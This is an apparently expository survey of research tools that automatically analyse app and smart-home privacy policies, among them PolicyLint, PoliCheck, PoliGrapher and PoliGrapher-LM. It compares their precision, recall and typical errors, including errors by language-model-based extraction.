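Andow and colleagues ran PolicyLint on the policies of 11,430 popular free Android apps. It flagged 9,906 "logical contradictions" in 1,618 policies (14.2%), where a policy denies collecting one kind of data but elsewhere discloses collecting the same kind or a more specific one. The researchers counted the reverse case separately, such as a policy that says the company collects personal information but not names, because a narrower exception to a broad statement is usually harmless.

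The researchers checked 510 of the flagged contradictions by hand and rejected only 14, which gives a precision of 97.3%. In one of the blatant cases, a company promised in bold type not to collect any personal information, then went on to mention names and email addresses. Another 59 policies came from three templates. The researchers emailed the companies and received 11 replies. Three companies corrected their policies, while one insisted that an email address is personal information only if it contains something identifying, such as the user's name.

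We can't infer the accuracy of the other flags from the 97.3%, because Andow and colleagues chose a few combinations of data types that looked especially problematic, such as personal information and email addresses, and started with the most popular apps. Usually only one of them judged each case.

### Adding purposes

Bui, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Consistency Analysis of Data-Usage Purposes in Mobile Apps*, addressed one of PolicyLint's main gaps with a system called PurPliance. In their example, an app's company promised not to share personal information with third parties "for their own direct marketing purposes". Without that last phrase, the sentence becomes a promise never to share personal information, and it conflicts with any sentence saying that the company does share it.

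PurPliance uses semantic role labelling, in which a neural network marks who did what, to whom and for what purpose. This works across many sentence structures, so the system depends less on fixed patterns. It splits "to provide and improve our services" into two purposes and assigns each to a category. It also records whose purpose it is, since an analytics company might process data for the app's developer or for itself. In the example above, PurPliance still reports a contradiction with a sentence about sharing data with partners for personalised ads, because advertising is a kind of marketing. It reports none with sentences about sharing for unrelated purposes.

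Bui and colleagues tested both systems on 108 policies that contained 189 contradictory pairs of sentences:

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyLint | 19% | 10% |
| PurPliance | 95% | 50% |

On this test, about four in five of the contradictions PolicyLint reported were false positives. PurPliance's reports were nearly all correct, but it missed half of the real contradictions.

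In a study of about 23,100 Android apps, PurPliance found potential contradictions in 18.1% of the policies, and data use that did not match the policy in 69.7% of the apps. The second figure is less certain because the system has to infer the purpose of each transmission from the data and the surrounding network traffic.

### The re-examined contradictions

Cui, Trimananda and colleagues (2022) examined PolicyLint's false alarms in more detail in *PoliGraph*, a paper about a tool that links statements across a whole policy. PolicyLint had reported 2,555 contradictions in their collection of app policies. They matched these to 1,566 pairs of statements extracted by their tool, which also records purposes, distinguishes children from other users, and separates actions such as sharing and selling.

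| Result of the comparison | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One tool treated a statement as negative and the other as affirmative | 183 | 11.7% |
| The statements concerned different purposes, people or actions | 731 | 46.7% |
| The statements conflicted only under PolicyLint's ontologies | 441 | 28.2% |
| The statements still conflicted | 211 | 13.5% |

Cui and colleagues attribute the first group mostly to PolicyLint misreading whether a sentence was negative. In the second group, the paired sentences usually described different actions, as they did in 624 pairs. For example, a company can truthfully say that it shares data with a partner and that it never sells that data, but PolicyLint turns both sentences into statements about what the partner collects. Other pairs in this group involved promises about children that PolicyLint applied to everyone.

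The 28.2% are pairs of statements that do not literally contradict each other but overlap according to PolicyLint's ontologies. In one policy, a company disclosed using "anonymous identifiers" and denied collecting personal information. The policy did not define these identifiers as personal information, but PolicyLint's ontology did.

Such a policy can still mislead people. Andow and colleagues point out that several US courts had ruled that device identifiers were not personal information, while the GDPR treats them as personal. A European user could reasonably object that the company's denial relied on the wrong definition, but that is different from saying the company contradicted itself.

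Cui and colleagues read the 211 remaining pairs and found only 53 real contradictions. In 114 pairs, the statements differed in some further detail, such as the source of the data, whether the user had consented, or the conditions under which the statement applied. For example, a company might collect no personal data when someone visits its website but collect some when they submit a request. The other 44 pairs involved language-processing errors or finer differences in meaning.

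The 53 real contradictions are 3.4% of the 1,566 pairs. The true share could be higher, because software dismissed most of the other pairs without a person reading them. In a smaller test set, the researchers checked all 83 of PolicyLint's contradictions by hand and found that seven (8%) were real.

Different definitions explain part of the gap between these results and the original 97.3%. Andow and colleagues counted some policies as contradictory because they disagreed with the company's definition of personal information. Even so, two other research groups found that most of PolicyLint's flags were false, so 14.2% is probably much too high an estimate of how many policies contradict themselves.

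Andow and colleagues call the flags "candidate contradictions" and say that a person must verify them. But that qualification is easily lost in news coverage. TechRadar's *Android app privacy policies contain contradictions about data collection* reported that just over 14% of the apps had contradictory policies. If a company's policy clearly distinguishes sharing from selling, a false flag suggests that the company deceives users when it doesn't.

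### Comparing policies with what apps send

Andow, Mahmud and colleagues (2020), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, combined PolicyLint with tests of apps' network traffic. Their system, PoliCheck, checks whether a company discloses the data that its app sends. An automated testing tool operated 13,796 Android apps while other software recorded what each app transmitted and to whom. This produced 45,603 data flows, which PoliCheck sorted into five groups:

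| Disclosure | What PoliCheck found in the policy | Data flows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The exact data type and recipient | 223 |
| Vague | A broader term, such as "third parties" | 25,578 |
| Omitted | No relevant statement | 14,409 |
| Incorrect | A denial that the flow happens | 1,930 |
| Ambiguous | Contradictory statements | 3,463 |

These counts come from the paper's text. Its summary table lists only 12,592 omitted flows, but the numbers in that table do not add up to the total.

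Overall, 42.4% of the apps had at least one omitted or incorrect disclosure. Earlier systems ignored who received the data, so they could accept a sentence about the developer collecting device identifiers as disclosure that an advertising company received them. Andow and colleagues calculate that ignoring recipients would wrongly clear up to 38.4% of apps.

In a manual check of 153 flows, PoliCheck was right about 139, a precision of 90.8%. The check excluded another 27 flows that could not be judged with confidence. PoliCheck did much worse on omitted disclosures, where 7 of 25 findings were false, mainly because companies had spread the disclosure over several sentences or sections. If the same rate applied to all 14,409 omitted flows, about 4,000 would be false, though a sample of 25 is too small for a reliable estimate.

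PolicyLint's designers had accepted low recall in exchange for high precision. This is reasonable when looking for contradictions, because a missed sentence usually means a missed contradiction. In PoliCheck, however, a missed sentence can make a company appear to have disclosed nothing. Cui and colleagues later measured PolicyLint's recall at 27% for 12 specific data types, and at 8% when the recipient was a third party. PoliCheck partly compensates by accepting broad statements such as "we share personal information with third parties". Still, third parties were the recipients in nearly all the flows it classed as omitted.

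The game Ant Smasher had 17 omitted disclosures. Its policy promised not to disclose device information without consent, except to service providers "in order to enable the existence of our Apps". The game might depend on advertising revenue, so the exception could cover sending data to advertisers, which would make the disclosure vague rather than omitted. Andow and colleagues conclude that a legal expert would need to decide, and criticise the wording as potentially deceptive.

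The difference matters because Andow and colleagues propose that regulators use PoliCheck to look for violations and that app stores use it to help decide which apps to remove. If the software misses a sentence in a company's policy, the company could face an investigation or have its app removed.

### Smart-home policies

In *Smart Home Privacy Policies Demystified*, Manandhar, Kafle and colleagues (2022) looked at how well these tools would handle policies for products such as cameras and door locks. They estimated that, because of how the policies are written, the tools "may incorrectly reason" about 196 of 284 policies (69%), but they did not count actual errors in each policy. Cui and colleagues state the finding more firmly, citing the study as showing that leading tools reason incorrectly about more than half of the policies examined.

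The researchers started with 596 companies whose products work with seven smart-home platforms, including Amazon Alexa and Apple HomeKit. They found policies covering the devices themselves for 292 companies and retrieved the text of 284. Two researchers independently labelled each policy's content and structure, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.95.

The structure of 58 policies was a problem. Twenty presented data practices in tables, 25 had sections for particular places such as California, and 25 linked to separate legal notices. Some did more than one of these. A program that analyses each sentence separately can miss the contents of a table or apply a rule for Californians to everyone.

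Vocabulary was a more common problem. At least 183 policies mentioned specific device data, such as video or motion, but PolicyLint extracted only two statements about such data. Polisis put "motion" in its "Other" category.

Manandhar and colleagues also measured how well PolicyLint's language model recognised data types and entities in 100 sentences from smart-home policies. Its precision was 57% and its recall 69%, rising to 77% and 76% after they trained it on 500 more sentences from such policies. This is direct evidence that the vocabulary problem exists and that more examples help, but better word recognition would not enable the tool to interpret a table.

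### Neural extraction for readers

In *Automated Extraction and Presentation of Data Practices in Privacy Policies*, Bui, Shin and colleagues (2021) wanted to help people read policies, so they needed high recall as well as high precision. A reader who sees some types of data highlighted may assume the company does not collect any others.

PI-Extract replaces PolicyLint's grammar rules with a neural network trained on labelled sentences. It finds phrases that name personal data and labels each one as collected, not collected, shared or not shared. Two researchers labelled about 2,600 data practices in 4,100 sentences from 30 of the OPP-115 policies to train and test the system. Their labels agreed with an F1 of 98.7%, though software had suggested some of them. PI-Extract achieved a higher F1 than a rule-based extractor modelled on PolicyLint.

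The labels contain less detail than a full tuple because they do not name the third party that receives the data. They also do not record conditions. For example, in "we do not share your personal information with third parties without your consent", PI-Extract labels the data as both shared and not shared.

PI-Extract shows its labels as highlights and short notes on the policy's original text, so a reader can resolve that apparent conflict. In an experiment with 150 people, average reading scores were 26.6% higher with these annotations than with plain text.

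## Linking statements across a whole policy: PoliGraph, 2023

PolicyLint, PurPliance and PI-Extract all analyse one sentence at a time, but policies often spread the information about a type of data over several sections. Cui and colleagues read 200 app policies and found that 135 did this. Of the 200, 104 had separate sections on how the company collects, uses and shares "personal information". To find out whether such a company gives advertisers their location, readers have to learn from one section that personal information includes location, and from another that advertisers receive personal information.

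To connect these statements, Cui and colleagues designed PoliGraph, a knowledge graph of a single policy, and PoliGrapher, a program that builds the graph from the policy's text. They presented both at a security conference in August 2023 and released a longer paper with revised test results in March 2025.

### Nodes, edges and inference

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them. In a PoliGraph, every node is a data type or an entity, and every edge is an arrow of one of two kinds:

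- A COLLECT edge points from an entity to a type of data that it collects, receives or uses. It can carry a list of purposes.
- A SUBSUME edge points from a broad term to a narrower one that it includes, such as from "personal information" to "location".

Formally, a PoliGraph is *G* = ⟨*D*, *N*; *S*, *C*; *P*⟩, where *D* is the set of data types, *N* the entities, *S* the SUBSUME edges, *C* the COLLECT edges and *P* the purposes. The edges must not form a loop, since a term cannot be narrower than itself.

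One term subsumes another if a chain of SUBSUME edges leads from the first to the second. Every term also subsumes itself. The program can then infer collection statements with a single rule:

> collect(*n*, *d*) is true if the graph has a COLLECT edge from some entity *n′* to some data type *d′*, where *n′* subsumes *n* and *d′* subsumes *d*.

In other words, a statement about a broad term also applies to every narrower term under it.

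### The KAYAK example

Cui and colleagues illustrate the rule with the policy of KAYAK, a travel search site. Three of its passages, shortened here, produce the following edges:

| Passage | Edges |
|---|---|
| KAYAK collects personal information, including location and device information such as IP addresses. It uses location to provide features. | we –COLLECT→ personal information; we –COLLECT→ location (to provide features); personal information –SUBSUME→ location; personal information –SUBSUME→ device information; device information –SUBSUME→ IP address |
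| KAYAK uses personal information to provide its services and authenticate accounts. | Adds two purposes to we –COLLECT→ personal information |
| KAYAK discloses personal information to travel partners and social networking services. | travel partners –COLLECT→ personal information; social networking services –COLLECT→ personal information |

The third passage adds a COLLECT edge from travel partners to personal information, and the first adds a SUBSUME edge from personal information to location. If *n* and *n′* are both travel partners, *d′* is personal information and *d* is location, the rule gives collect(travel partners, location), even though no passage mentions the two together. The rule also gives collect(travel partners, IP address) through a chain of two SUBSUME edges.

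This inference is uncertain, because KAYAK might give its travel partners only names and email addresses, which are also personal information. Cui and colleagues interpret the result as something the company *may* do, but the tuple (travel partners, collect, location) looks the same whether the company stated it outright or the program inferred it. They also note that broad terms leave users unsure which data a company shares, and they found 710 policies that describe collection by third parties in terms broad enough to cover several categories of data.

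Purposes also pass down the graph. Under the formal definition, KAYAK collects location for all three purposes in the table, because two of them apply to personal information in general. The paper's discussion lists only "provide features" for location, which is probably closer to how a person would read the policy.

Exceptions are a more serious problem, because the standard version of PoliGrapher leaves out negative statements. If KAYAK's policy also said "We never give travel partners your location," the graph would still imply that travel partners collect it. The extended version, which Cui and colleagues used to recheck PolicyLint's contradictions, would detect the sentence but report a conflict instead of an exception to the general rule. Neither version records conditions, so a company that shares location only when users turn on location services gets the same edge as one that shares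 every user's location.

### Company definitions and legal definitions

The SUBSUME edges in a policy's graph make up its local ontology, which records how that company defines its terms. In a conference talk, Cui and colleagues contrasted two policies that mention device information, one of which counts it as personal information and the other as non-personal. The sentence "We collect personal information" therefore covers IP addresses in the first policy but not in the second. PolicyLint, which combined definitions from thousands of policies into one ontology, could not make this distinction.

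A global ontology contains definitions from outside the policy. Cui and colleagues used the CCPA, California's privacy law, to build one for data types. They grouped the data types that the law names, such as email and IP addresses, into categories such as contact information. Where the law names only a category, they added common examples, such as fingerprints under biometric information. A second global ontology sorts 4,709 companies and other entities into six categories, including advertisers and social media.

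Keeping the two kinds of ontology separate lets researchers compare a company's definitions with the law's. In 1,339 of 5,255 policies (25.5%), at least one definition differed from the global ontology. For example, 123 policies described location as non-personal information, and 126 described IP addresses that way. One company, Paleblue, invited users to share "non-personal information" that included their date of birth and gender.

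The 25.5% includes 76 policies that list IP addresses as a kind of location data, which is reasonable because an IP address can reveal roughly where someone is. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how many policies mislead people. Cui and colleagues also point out that a different law, such as the GDPR, could lead to a different global ontology.

The graphs also show where definitions seem to be missing. The term "profile information" appears in 178 policies, but PoliGrapher found a definition in only 17. Some of the other 161 may define it in a way the program did not recognise.

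### How one false edge spreads

The rule that lets PoliGrapher combine true statements also multiplies false ones. Suppose KAYAK's policy contained the invented sentence "We do not share your personal information with advertisers," and the program overlooked the "not". It would add a COLLECT edge from advertisers to personal information, which produces four false statements:

- Advertisers collect personal information.
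- Advertisers collect location.
- Advertisers collect device information.
- Advertisers collect IP addresses.

If the policy elsewhere named two companies as examples of advertisers, the same four statements would also apply to each company, for a total of 12. In general, the number of statements is the number of entities the edge covers multiplied by the number of data types it covers.

A single false or missing SUBSUME edge can cause several errors. A false edge from personal information to credit card numbers would imply that KAYAK, its travel partners and social networking services all collect credit card numbers. Without the edge from personal information to location, the graph would no longer show that travel partners and social networking services may receive users' locations.

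Cui and colleagues found that false edges rarely spread like this in practice, though they do not give a figure. Most of the false edges they saw involved irrelevant phrases. For example, PoliGrapher turned "the app may use third party code" into an edge meaning that the company collects a data type called "third party code". This error does not spread if no other terms are connected to that node.

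A reviewer who finds a bad edge can fix all the false statements that come from it by deleting it. PoliGrapher stores the source text with each edge, which makes bad edges easier to find. But an inferred statement can depend on several edges. To verify that travel partners collect IP addresses, for example, a reviewer has to check one COLLECT edge and two SUBSUME edges, which may come from different sections of the policy.

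*An LLM-enabled semantic-centric framework to consume privacy policies* (2025) describes a later system that builds a different kind of graph. Each data practice has its own node, which links to the data, purpose and parties involved and includes the original passage for auditing.

### How PoliGrapher builds the graph

PoliGrapher first removes menus and other clutter from the web page, then arranges the remaining text as a tree of headings, paragraphs and list items. A grammatical parser can extract little from a list item such as "Location" because it is not a sentence. The program therefore produces three versions of each item: the item alone, the item with the sentence that introduces the list, and the item with both that sentence and the heading above it. At least one of these should form a complete sentence.

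The language-processing library spaCy then identifies each sentence's parts of speech and grammatical structure. A separate model finds the phrases that name data types and entities. PolicyLint's equivalent was trained on 500 hand-labelled sentences. To train theirs, Cui and colleagues generated 50,000 artificial sentences by filling 30 templates with data types and about 12,000 names of companies, products and kinds of service. They added 200 real policies that existing software had labelled. On about 620 sentences from other policies, the model found 89.4% of the data types and entities, and 96.1% of its labels were correct.

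Five modules then look for relations between the phrases:

| Module | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Collection | About 40 verbs, such as "collect", "share", "sell" and "store", in some 20 sets of grammatical patterns |
| Subsumption | 11 ways of giving examples, such as "including" and "such as" |
| Purpose | Phrases such as "in order to provide ads" or "for advertising purposes" |
| Coreference | What words such as "they" and "this information" refer to |
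| Lists | Connections between list items and the sentence that introduces them |

The coreference module links "this information" to the nearest preceding data type, which PolicyLint could not do. In KAYAK's policy, "We use this information to provide features" comes just after "Location", so the module links the phrase to "Location".

The researchers tested the module on 200 such references. It resolved 168 correctly, got four partly right, and failed on 28. The four partly right cases referred to several things, and the module can choose only one. In the invented passage "We collect your name and email address. We share this information with advertisers," for example, it would link only one of the two data types to advertisers.

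In the last step, normalisation, PoliGrapher gives different phrases for the same thing a single name. It changes "contact details" and "contact data" to "contact information", and replaces "Firebase" with the name of its owner, Google. It then merges nodes with the same name, which connects the sections of a policy. For example, "personal information" in KAYAK's disclosure section becomes the same node as "personal information" in its collection section.

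Normalisation can also erase a distinction the company intended. In one policy, the company said it shares data with "internal third parties" but not with "unaffiliated third parties", and PoliGrapher treated both as unspecified third parties.

The program also sorts purposes into five groups: services, security, legal, advertising and analytics. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, the purpose classifier had a precision of 91.0% and a recall of 94.8%. They do not report how often the purpose module finds purposes in the first place. Only about a third of the COLLECT edges in their main dataset have a purpose attached.

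None of this requires a large language model. According to Cui and colleagues' guide to the software, a server with a graphics processor can analyse 6,084 policies in under three and a half hours, or about two seconds per policy.

### Accuracy

Cui and colleagues ran PoliGrapher on 6,084 policies used by 13,626 Android apps and got graphs for 5,255 of them. They checked a sample of edges from 100 graphs against the policies and found a precision of 90.4% for COLLECT edges and 87.7% for SUBSUME edges. They did not measure recall for this sample because they found it hard to label every data type and entity in a policy without bias.

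To compare the program with PolicyLint, they ran a narrower test on 200 policies and 12 specific data types. They also switched off parts of PoliGrapher to find out how much each contributed:

| Tool | Precision | Recall | Recall for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoliGrapher | 97.2% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Without the coreference module | 97.1% | 60.0% | 57.9% |
| Without the list module | 97.2% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
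| Limited to links within a section | 97.4% | 56.0% | 49.2% |
| Limited to links within a sentence | 97.0% | 45.9% | 35.0% |
| Without the subsumption module | 97.4% | 33.7% | 26.8% |
| PolicyLint | 93.1% | 27.2% | 8.2% |

Even when limited to single sentences, PoliGrapher found many more statements than PolicyLint. Better language processing therefore explains about half of the improvement in recall, and links between sentences explain the rest. The links matter most for statements about third parties, where they raise recall from 35.0% to 71.1%. Companies tend to describe sharing in broad terms and list the specific data elsewhere.

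Subsumption makes the largest difference because policies often mention specific data types only as examples of a broader category. Without SUBSUME edges, the program cannot connect an email address to the contact information a company says it shares.

The 97.2% precision was measured on a fairly easy task. Eight of the 12 data types were technical identifiers, such as a phone's serial number, and the others were names, email addresses, phone numbers and locations. The test did not cover health information, payment details or photos. It also distinguished only between the company and third parties, so an output that named advertisers instead of analytics providers would still count as correct. Purposes and conditions did not affect the score.

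The recall figures depend on how thoroughly the researchers searched for correct statements. In the original paper, Cui and colleagues had a ground truth of 878 statements, and PoliGrapher's recall was 70.6%. For the longer paper, they also checked the output of PoliGrapher-LM, a later version that uses a large language model, and the ground truth grew to 950. PoliGrapher produced the same number of statements, but its recall fell to 65.5%.

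Cui and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated recall. To save time, they used keyword searches to find passages that might mention the 12 data types instead of reading the policies in full, so they may have missed some statements.

An independent test also found the tool's output less complete than that of two large language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) had the tool and the models count how often specific types of data appear across ten policies from popular apps, including TikTok and WhatsApp. They still recommend combining language models with older tools such as this one, which cost less and are easier to run on large collections.

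### What PoliGrapher misses and misreads

Most omissions happen because the program relies on grammar. It cannot read tables, and it misses lists that contain no full sentence, such as the heading "Information we collect" followed by "Name" and "Gender". A person would find either format easier to read than a long paragraph, and Cui and colleagues note that companies increasingly use tables for that reason. A company that makes its policy clearer for customers can therefore appear to collect less data than it does.

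The program also misses sentences that do not fit its patterns. One policy introduced a list with "Among the types of Personal Data that we collect", followed by "there are" and "Cookies". The researchers could have written a rule for this, but they included only common patterns to keep the program simple. The program misses more statements when sentences are long and complicated, because the parser often gets their structure wrong.

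PoliGrapher also produces false statements when it treats a negative sentence as a positive one, which it sometimes does despite checking for words such as "not" and "never". It can also mistake questions, which some companies use as headings, for positive statements. In an invented example, the heading "Do we share your data with advertisers?" is followed by "No." If the program reads the question as a statement, it reports the opposite of what the company promised.

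Some companies also refer to themselves by name instead of "we", and PoliGrapher can mistake the name for a third party. This is one reason its precision was 92.8% for third parties but 99.8% for the company itself. This error is worse for a reader than picking up an irrelevant phrase such as "third party code", because it makes ordinary collection look like sharing with an outsider.

### Why the output is a lower bound

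Because PoliGrapher's precision is high and its recall is limited, Cui and colleagues recommend treating its output as a lower bound on what a policy discloses. For example, it found that 3,346 of the 5,255 policies mention collecting software identifiers, mostly cookies, and the real number is probably higher. It found only 110 policies that mention biometric data, but some of the other 5,145 may mention it too.

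It is not a strict lower bound, since about one in ten COLLECT edges in the wider sample was wrong. The omissions are also uneven. If one company uses tables and another writes full sentences, the difference between their graphs may reflect only the formatting. In their original paper, Cui and colleagues say human experts should validate the results, especially for individual policies.

Some of the 829 policies without a graph do not mention collecting any data, while others use HTML that the program could not process. An empty result can therefore mean either that the company discloses no data collection or that the software failed.

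Higher recall makes some false accusations less likely. Cui and colleagues repeated PoliCheck's comparison of policies with network traffic, using 8,757 apps from the original dataset and 2019 versions of their policies. PoliCheck had underestimated the number of clear disclosures for every data type they examined. PoliGrapher found clear disclosures for 72 of the 85 apps that sent phone numbers and 47 of the 79 that sent email addresses. The other apps might still have disclosed the practice in a table or an unusual sentence.

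### Unspecified data and unspecified third parties

Policies often use words such as "information" and "third parties" without saying which information or third parties they mean. PoliGrapher represents these terms with nodes called "unspecified data" and "unspecified third party". At least one of these nodes appears in 3,785 graphs (72.0%).

The percentage is high partly because of how companies organise their policies. A section on sharing may mention only "your information" because an earlier section has already listed the data. A section on purposes may leave out both the data and the recipient. KAYAK's policy, for example, mentions disclosing "your information to third parties" to protect rights and property. PoliGrapher records this as an unspecified third party collecting unspecified data for security.

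The program could instead assume that "information" means everything the company collects. For KAYAK, that would imply that unnamed third parties receive users' locations and IP addresses. It could also treat "your information" as "personal information", which is how many people would understand it. Cui and colleagues rejected such assumptions because companies do not use these words consistently, even within one policy. This cautious approach avoids false statements, but it can miss connections that a careful reader would make. A reviewer who goes back to the policy may be able to work out the missing data type from an earlier section, but cannot identify a third party that the company never named.

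## Prompting language models to extract data practices, from 2023

Polisis learned from passages that law students had labelled, and PoliGrapher relied on grammatical patterns that its designers wrote. Before tools like these could extract a new kind of statement, such as how long a company keeps voice recordings, researchers had to label more examples or write more rules.

Researchers can describe the task to a large language model in a prompt, a set of ordinary-language instructions sent with the policy text. The model needs few or no examples because it has already learned from an enormous amount of other writing. Adding voice recordings to the types of data it looks for may take only one more line in the prompt.

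This flexibility brought a new kind of error, in which the model names a type of data or a recipient that the policy never mentions. This can happen because a language model writes its answer word by word, whereas Polisis could only choose from a fixed set of labels and PolicyLint built its statements from phrases in the policy.

### Early experiments

The first studies gave language models the old task of labelling passages. *PolicyGPT* (September 2023) describes prompting several models to assign broad labels such as "first-party collection". *Large Language Models* (Rodriguez, Yang and colleagues, May 2024) offers guidance on choosing models, settings and prompts for analysing large numbers of policies.

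Goknil (2024), in *Privacy Policy Analysis through Prompt Engineering for LLMs*, tested several LLaMA and GPT models on OPP-115. The models reached F1 scores of 0.8 and above against the labels that most annotators had chosen, which was comparable to existing tools and took much less training effort. These scores measure how well the models label text, not how well they extract full statements.

### How PoliGrapher-LM works

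In 2025, Cui and colleagues took on the harder task with PoliGrapher-LM, a version of PoliGrapher that uses a language model to build the same kind of graph. They considered it impractical at the time to have a model extract everything from a long policy at once, so their program gives the model a series of small tasks and checks its answers with ordinary code. They tested it with GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model.

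The program first converts the web page to Markdown, a plain-text format that preserves headings, lists and tables. It then splits the text into overlapping chunks of about 500 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 375 words, without breaking up any paragraph, list item or table. It puts the relevant headings at the top of each chunk. Longer chunks would give the model more context, but Cui and colleagues were concerned that models perform worse on long texts. Short chunks also make it easier to match the output to the policy.

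The main prompt contains instructions and five worked examples. The model must list every statement about personal data in the chunk and break each one into seven parameters. An invented example of such a statement is "Unless you opt in, we will not share your email address with event sponsors for marketing."

| Parameter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What happens to the data | share |
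| Data | The type of data | your email address |
| Processor | Who performs the action | we |
| Recipient | Who receives the data | event sponsors |
| Purpose | Why | for marketing |
| Context | Any other conditions | Unless you opt in |
| Prohibition | Whether the statement denies or forbids the action | true |

The model has to copy the first six from the text word for word, so the program can check each phrase by searching the chunk for it. It discards any phrase it cannot find, but allows for small differences because the model sometimes drops a plural ending. Across 200 policies, the program discarded 1,085 statements, or 7.4% of the model's output. Often the model had copied a worked example from the prompt as if it came from the policy.

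To reduce omissions, the program then uses a technique called reflection. It prompts the model to check whether there are more statements to add and, if the output is yes, prompts it to continue. The program stops when the output is no or after the third round.

| Round | Statements that passed the quotation check | Share of output discarded |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13,291 | 6.9% |
| Second | 265 | 26.0% |
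| Third | 30 | 23.1% |

Reflection contributed only 2.2% of the statements that passed, and about a quarter of what the model added in the later rounds failed the check. The technique also depends on the model to detect its own omissions. If the model wrongly answers that nothing is missing, the program moves on to the next chunk.

The language model also takes over normalisation, the merging of different phrases for the same thing. The program marks the data types in the text and gives the model a list of standard terms, with definitions, to match them to. The model can list several data types that a phrase such as "this information" refers to, whereas the older PoliGrapher could link such a phrase to only one. Cui and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 91.0% of the model's matches to standard terms were correct.

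Another prompt asks the model to classify each organisation as the company itself or a third party, which it did correctly 98.5% of the time. One example in this prompt classifies "our affiliated companies" as the company itself, so if a firm shares data with other businesses in its corporate group, the graph may show no sharing with third parties. Some users would disagree with that choice but would have to read the prompt to discover it.

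Finally, the program combines the statements from all the chunks into a graph. It keeps negative statements, which the standard version of PoliGrapher leaves out, but it does not yet use the contexts. In the example above, the model correctly extracted "Unless you opt in", but the program dropped it, so the graph would show that event sponsors do not receive the email address.

### Comparison with a plain prompt

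Cui and colleagues tested PoliGrapher-LM on the same 200 policies and specific data types as the grammar-based PoliGrapher. They also tried a much simpler method, giving GPT-4o mini a list of data types and asking whether the company or third parties collected, used or received each one. They told the model not to read too much into the text, but did not make it quote the policy or review its answer.

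| Method | Precision | Recall | Precision for third parties | Recall for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 92.7% | 49.8% | 87.6% |
| PoliGrapher-LM, GPT-4o mini | 92.8% | 83.2% | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| PoliGrapher, grammar-based | 97.2% | 65.5% | 92.8% | 71.1% |

At these rates, for every 100 statements in the policies, the plain prompt would find about 93 and add 49 false ones. PoliGrapher-LM would find 83 and add 6, and the grammar-based tool would find 66 and add 2. The plain prompt and the grammar-based tool have almost the same F1, at 77% and 78%, although the plain prompt's errors are mostly false statements and the grammar-based tool's are mostly omissions. PoliGrapher-LM's F1 is 88%.

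The plain prompt gave the worst results for third parties, where half of the model's statements were false. Cui and colleagues found that the model over-interpreted vague language. In a hypothetical example, the model might output that partners receive the phone's serial number when the policy mentions only "device information".

Cui and colleagues credit PoliGrapher-LM's higher precision to its checks and to reflection. However, reflection mainly adds statements, and the quotation check removed only 7.4% of the output. The requirement to quote probably helped more, because a model that has to copy a phrase before classifying it cannot easily label "device information" as a serial number. The researchers did not switch off the parts one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

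PoliGrapher-LM has higher recall than the grammar-based PoliGrapher because it can read tables and handle sentences that the older tool's patterns do not cover. For example, it extracted a statement about a registration process "where you may be required to provide" details including age and birthday, which PoliGrapher missed. The language model also found a few statements that human readers had overlooked.

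PoliGrapher-LM used about 110,000 input tokens per policy, far more than the policies themselves contain, presumably because the program sends its long instructions with every chunk. This cost about $0.017 per policy with GPT-4o mini and would have cost about $0.55 with the larger GPT-4o. Cui and colleagues say cost kept them from running it on their full collection of 6,084 policies. At these rates, the full run would have cost roughly $100 with GPT-4o mini and $3,300 with GPT-4o.

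### What a quotation check catches

A quotation check establishes that a phrase appears in the policy. It does not establish that the model has combined the phrases correctly. Suppose a policy contains two invented sentences: "We share your email address with our delivery partner. We share your location with advertisers only if you opt in." A model could make any of these errors:

| Model's output | Error | Result of the check |
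|---|---|---|
| The delivery partner receives health records | Hallucination | Discarded, because "health records" is not in the text |
| Advertisers receive the email address | Wrong recipient | Passes |
| Advertisers receive the location | Missing condition | Passes |
| Advertisers never receive the location | Reversed meaning | Passes |
| No statement about location | Omission | Nothing to check |

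The reversed statement passes because the prohibition parameter is only a true-or-false value, so the program has no phrase to look for. Phrase matching can also mislead, because a simple search for "personal information" succeeds even if the policy contains only "non-personal information".

Newer models can quote policies much more accurately than they draw conclusions from them. Aryal and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to find contradictions in ten app policies and quote the conflicting sentences. They then searched the policies for 1,504 quoted sentences. Between 92.2% and 98.2% matched, depending on the model and prompt. Of the unmatched sentences, those they examined had been shortened or merged, and none were fabricated.

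Precision ranged from 9.1% to 26.3%, so at least seven in ten reported contradictions were false, even though nearly all the quotations were genuine. In one case, a model accurately quoted WhatsApp's policy as naming an Irish company as the service provider for European users and a US company as the contact for privacy questions, but these two statements are compatible.

### When an error is a dispute about meaning

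Some of PoliGrapher-LM's errors are debatable. For example, one policy said that the company collected personal information from people who registered for its newsletters, and that it used a third-party provider, MailChimp, to deliver the newsletters. PoliGrapher-LM concluded that MailChimp may collect personal information.

Cui and colleagues counted this as wrong because the two sentences had no data type or organisation in common. But a company needs an address to email a newsletter, and many readers would therefore accept the model's output. A cautious lawyer might still object that the policy does not specify which data MailChimp receives. Checking quotations against the policy cannot settle this, since "MailChimp" and "personal information" both appear in the text.

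In another case, the language model matched "mobile device unique device id" to the standard term for an Android ID. Cui and colleagues concede that the match was "not completely wrong", but they counted it as an error, partly because those keywords were not in the rules of the older tool they were comparing the model with.

Cui and colleagues say that such disagreements largely account for PoliGrapher-LM's lower precision compared with PoliGrapher. They do not report the number of disagreements, so readers cannot calculate a corrected figure. They also point out that true-or-false labels do not suit vague policies. The same problem led Marotta-Wurgler and Stein to accept two answers to some questions.

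### Training a model on labelled examples

Fine-tuning, an alternative to relying on a prompt alone, trains a language model further on labelled examples of one task. In *Automating Governing Knowledge Commons and Contextual Integrity (GKC-CI) Privacy Policy Annotations*, Chanenson, Pickering and Apthorpe (2025) fine-tuned and compared 50 models. These were versions of a few base models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, that differed in factors such as how long they were trained. The first version of the paper appeared in November 2023.

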